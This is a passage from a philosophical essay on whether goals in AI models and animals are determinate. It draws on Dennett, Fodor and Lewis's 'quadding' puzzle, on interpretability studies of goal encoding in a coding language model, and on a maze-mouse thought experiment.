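A realist may say that the goal is a state inside the system and that behaviour is only a clue to it. Dennett attributes a similar view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this view, beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour is a noisy copy of a cleaner one in the brain. Dennett replies that the visible pattern could instead be the combined effect of many small processes, with no cleaner version anywhere.

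Some language models do seem to contain such states. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, multi-step programming tasks. They found that 122 of its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, encode the next step in their outputs. From these outputs alone, the model could describe the step in words about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent of the time three tokens before it began writing the step. The encoding also influences what the model does, because when the researchers transplanted it from that later point into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step about 87 per cent of the time, using different code.

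Rajcic and Søgaard got a negative result with a different method. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers that saw only the networks' raw weights couldn't tell which task each network had learned. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. But the classifiers may have been unsuited to raw weights, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede. Sen Sharma and colleagues had an easier problem because they looked at what a single model computes as it runs.

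Internal evidence could help show whether the five wrong turns were slips or exceptions. If the state just before a wrong turn represents "get the cheese", the turn was a slip, and if it represents "avoid the cheese here", the turn was an exception. Existing methods may not be precise enough to tell. In the coding experiments, another language model judged whether a description matched the step, and it accepted partial agreement, so the test might not distinguish "check for palindromes" from "check for palindromes, except in words of nine letters". The prompts also stated every step explicitly, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward. If so, part of what determines the goal is outside the model's internal state.

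We would also have to interpret the internal state. Lewis discusses a puzzle about a person who seems to be adding but might be "quadding", which gives the same answers as addition until the numbers get very large and then always gives 5. Whatever is written in the person's brain, we could read it as an instruction to quadd. So a perverse reading can fit an internal state as well as it fits behaviour, and we again need a preference for simpler contents to rule it out.

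### No goal, an indeterminate goal, or a hidden one

The evidence suggests that the mouse near p = 0.484 has no goal involving cheese or water, because neither goal predicts its choices better than coin flips do. This conclusion would be stronger if the mouse kept choosing the same way when we moved the cheese or made the mouse hungrier. If it began to follow the cheese, we would have to look for a goal we had left off the list, such as wanting cheese only when hungry.

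A goal is determinate but hard to identify if the leading candidates differ on something we haven't tested yet, and testing it gives one candidate a lead that keeps growing. The mouse with five mistakes could be an example, if repeated runs kept increasing one goal's lead until no reasonable change of language could reverse it.

Indeterminacy is harder to show. Some goal must explain the mouse's behaviour much better than indifference does, and the mouse must adapt when we change the consequences of its actions. Two goals must also stay within a few bits of each other after many trials that could have separated them. Which goal wins must depend on the language, and no combined goal can do better than both. The mouse may also have no settled response to situations where the goals differ. In Lewis's puzzle, the person might respond to very large numbers by giving up on the homework instead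 of adding or quadding. Similarly, if we opened a closed wing of the maze and the mouse refused to go in, we couldn't use that response to choose between "wants cheese" and "wants cheese, except in the closed wing". Lewis would still choose the plain goal by default.

No finite set of tests can prove that a goal is indeterminate, because the next test might produce a growing margin. Realists like Fodor could also hold that an inner state determines the goal even if all possible behaviour does not, whereas Dennett would say that nothing deeper needs to determine it. A goal can also be determinate in one part of the behaviour and indeterminate in another. If the mouse takes the cheese at 95 junctions on every run, and follows the cheese when we move it, there is little doubt about what it wants there, even if nothing determines what it wants at the other five.
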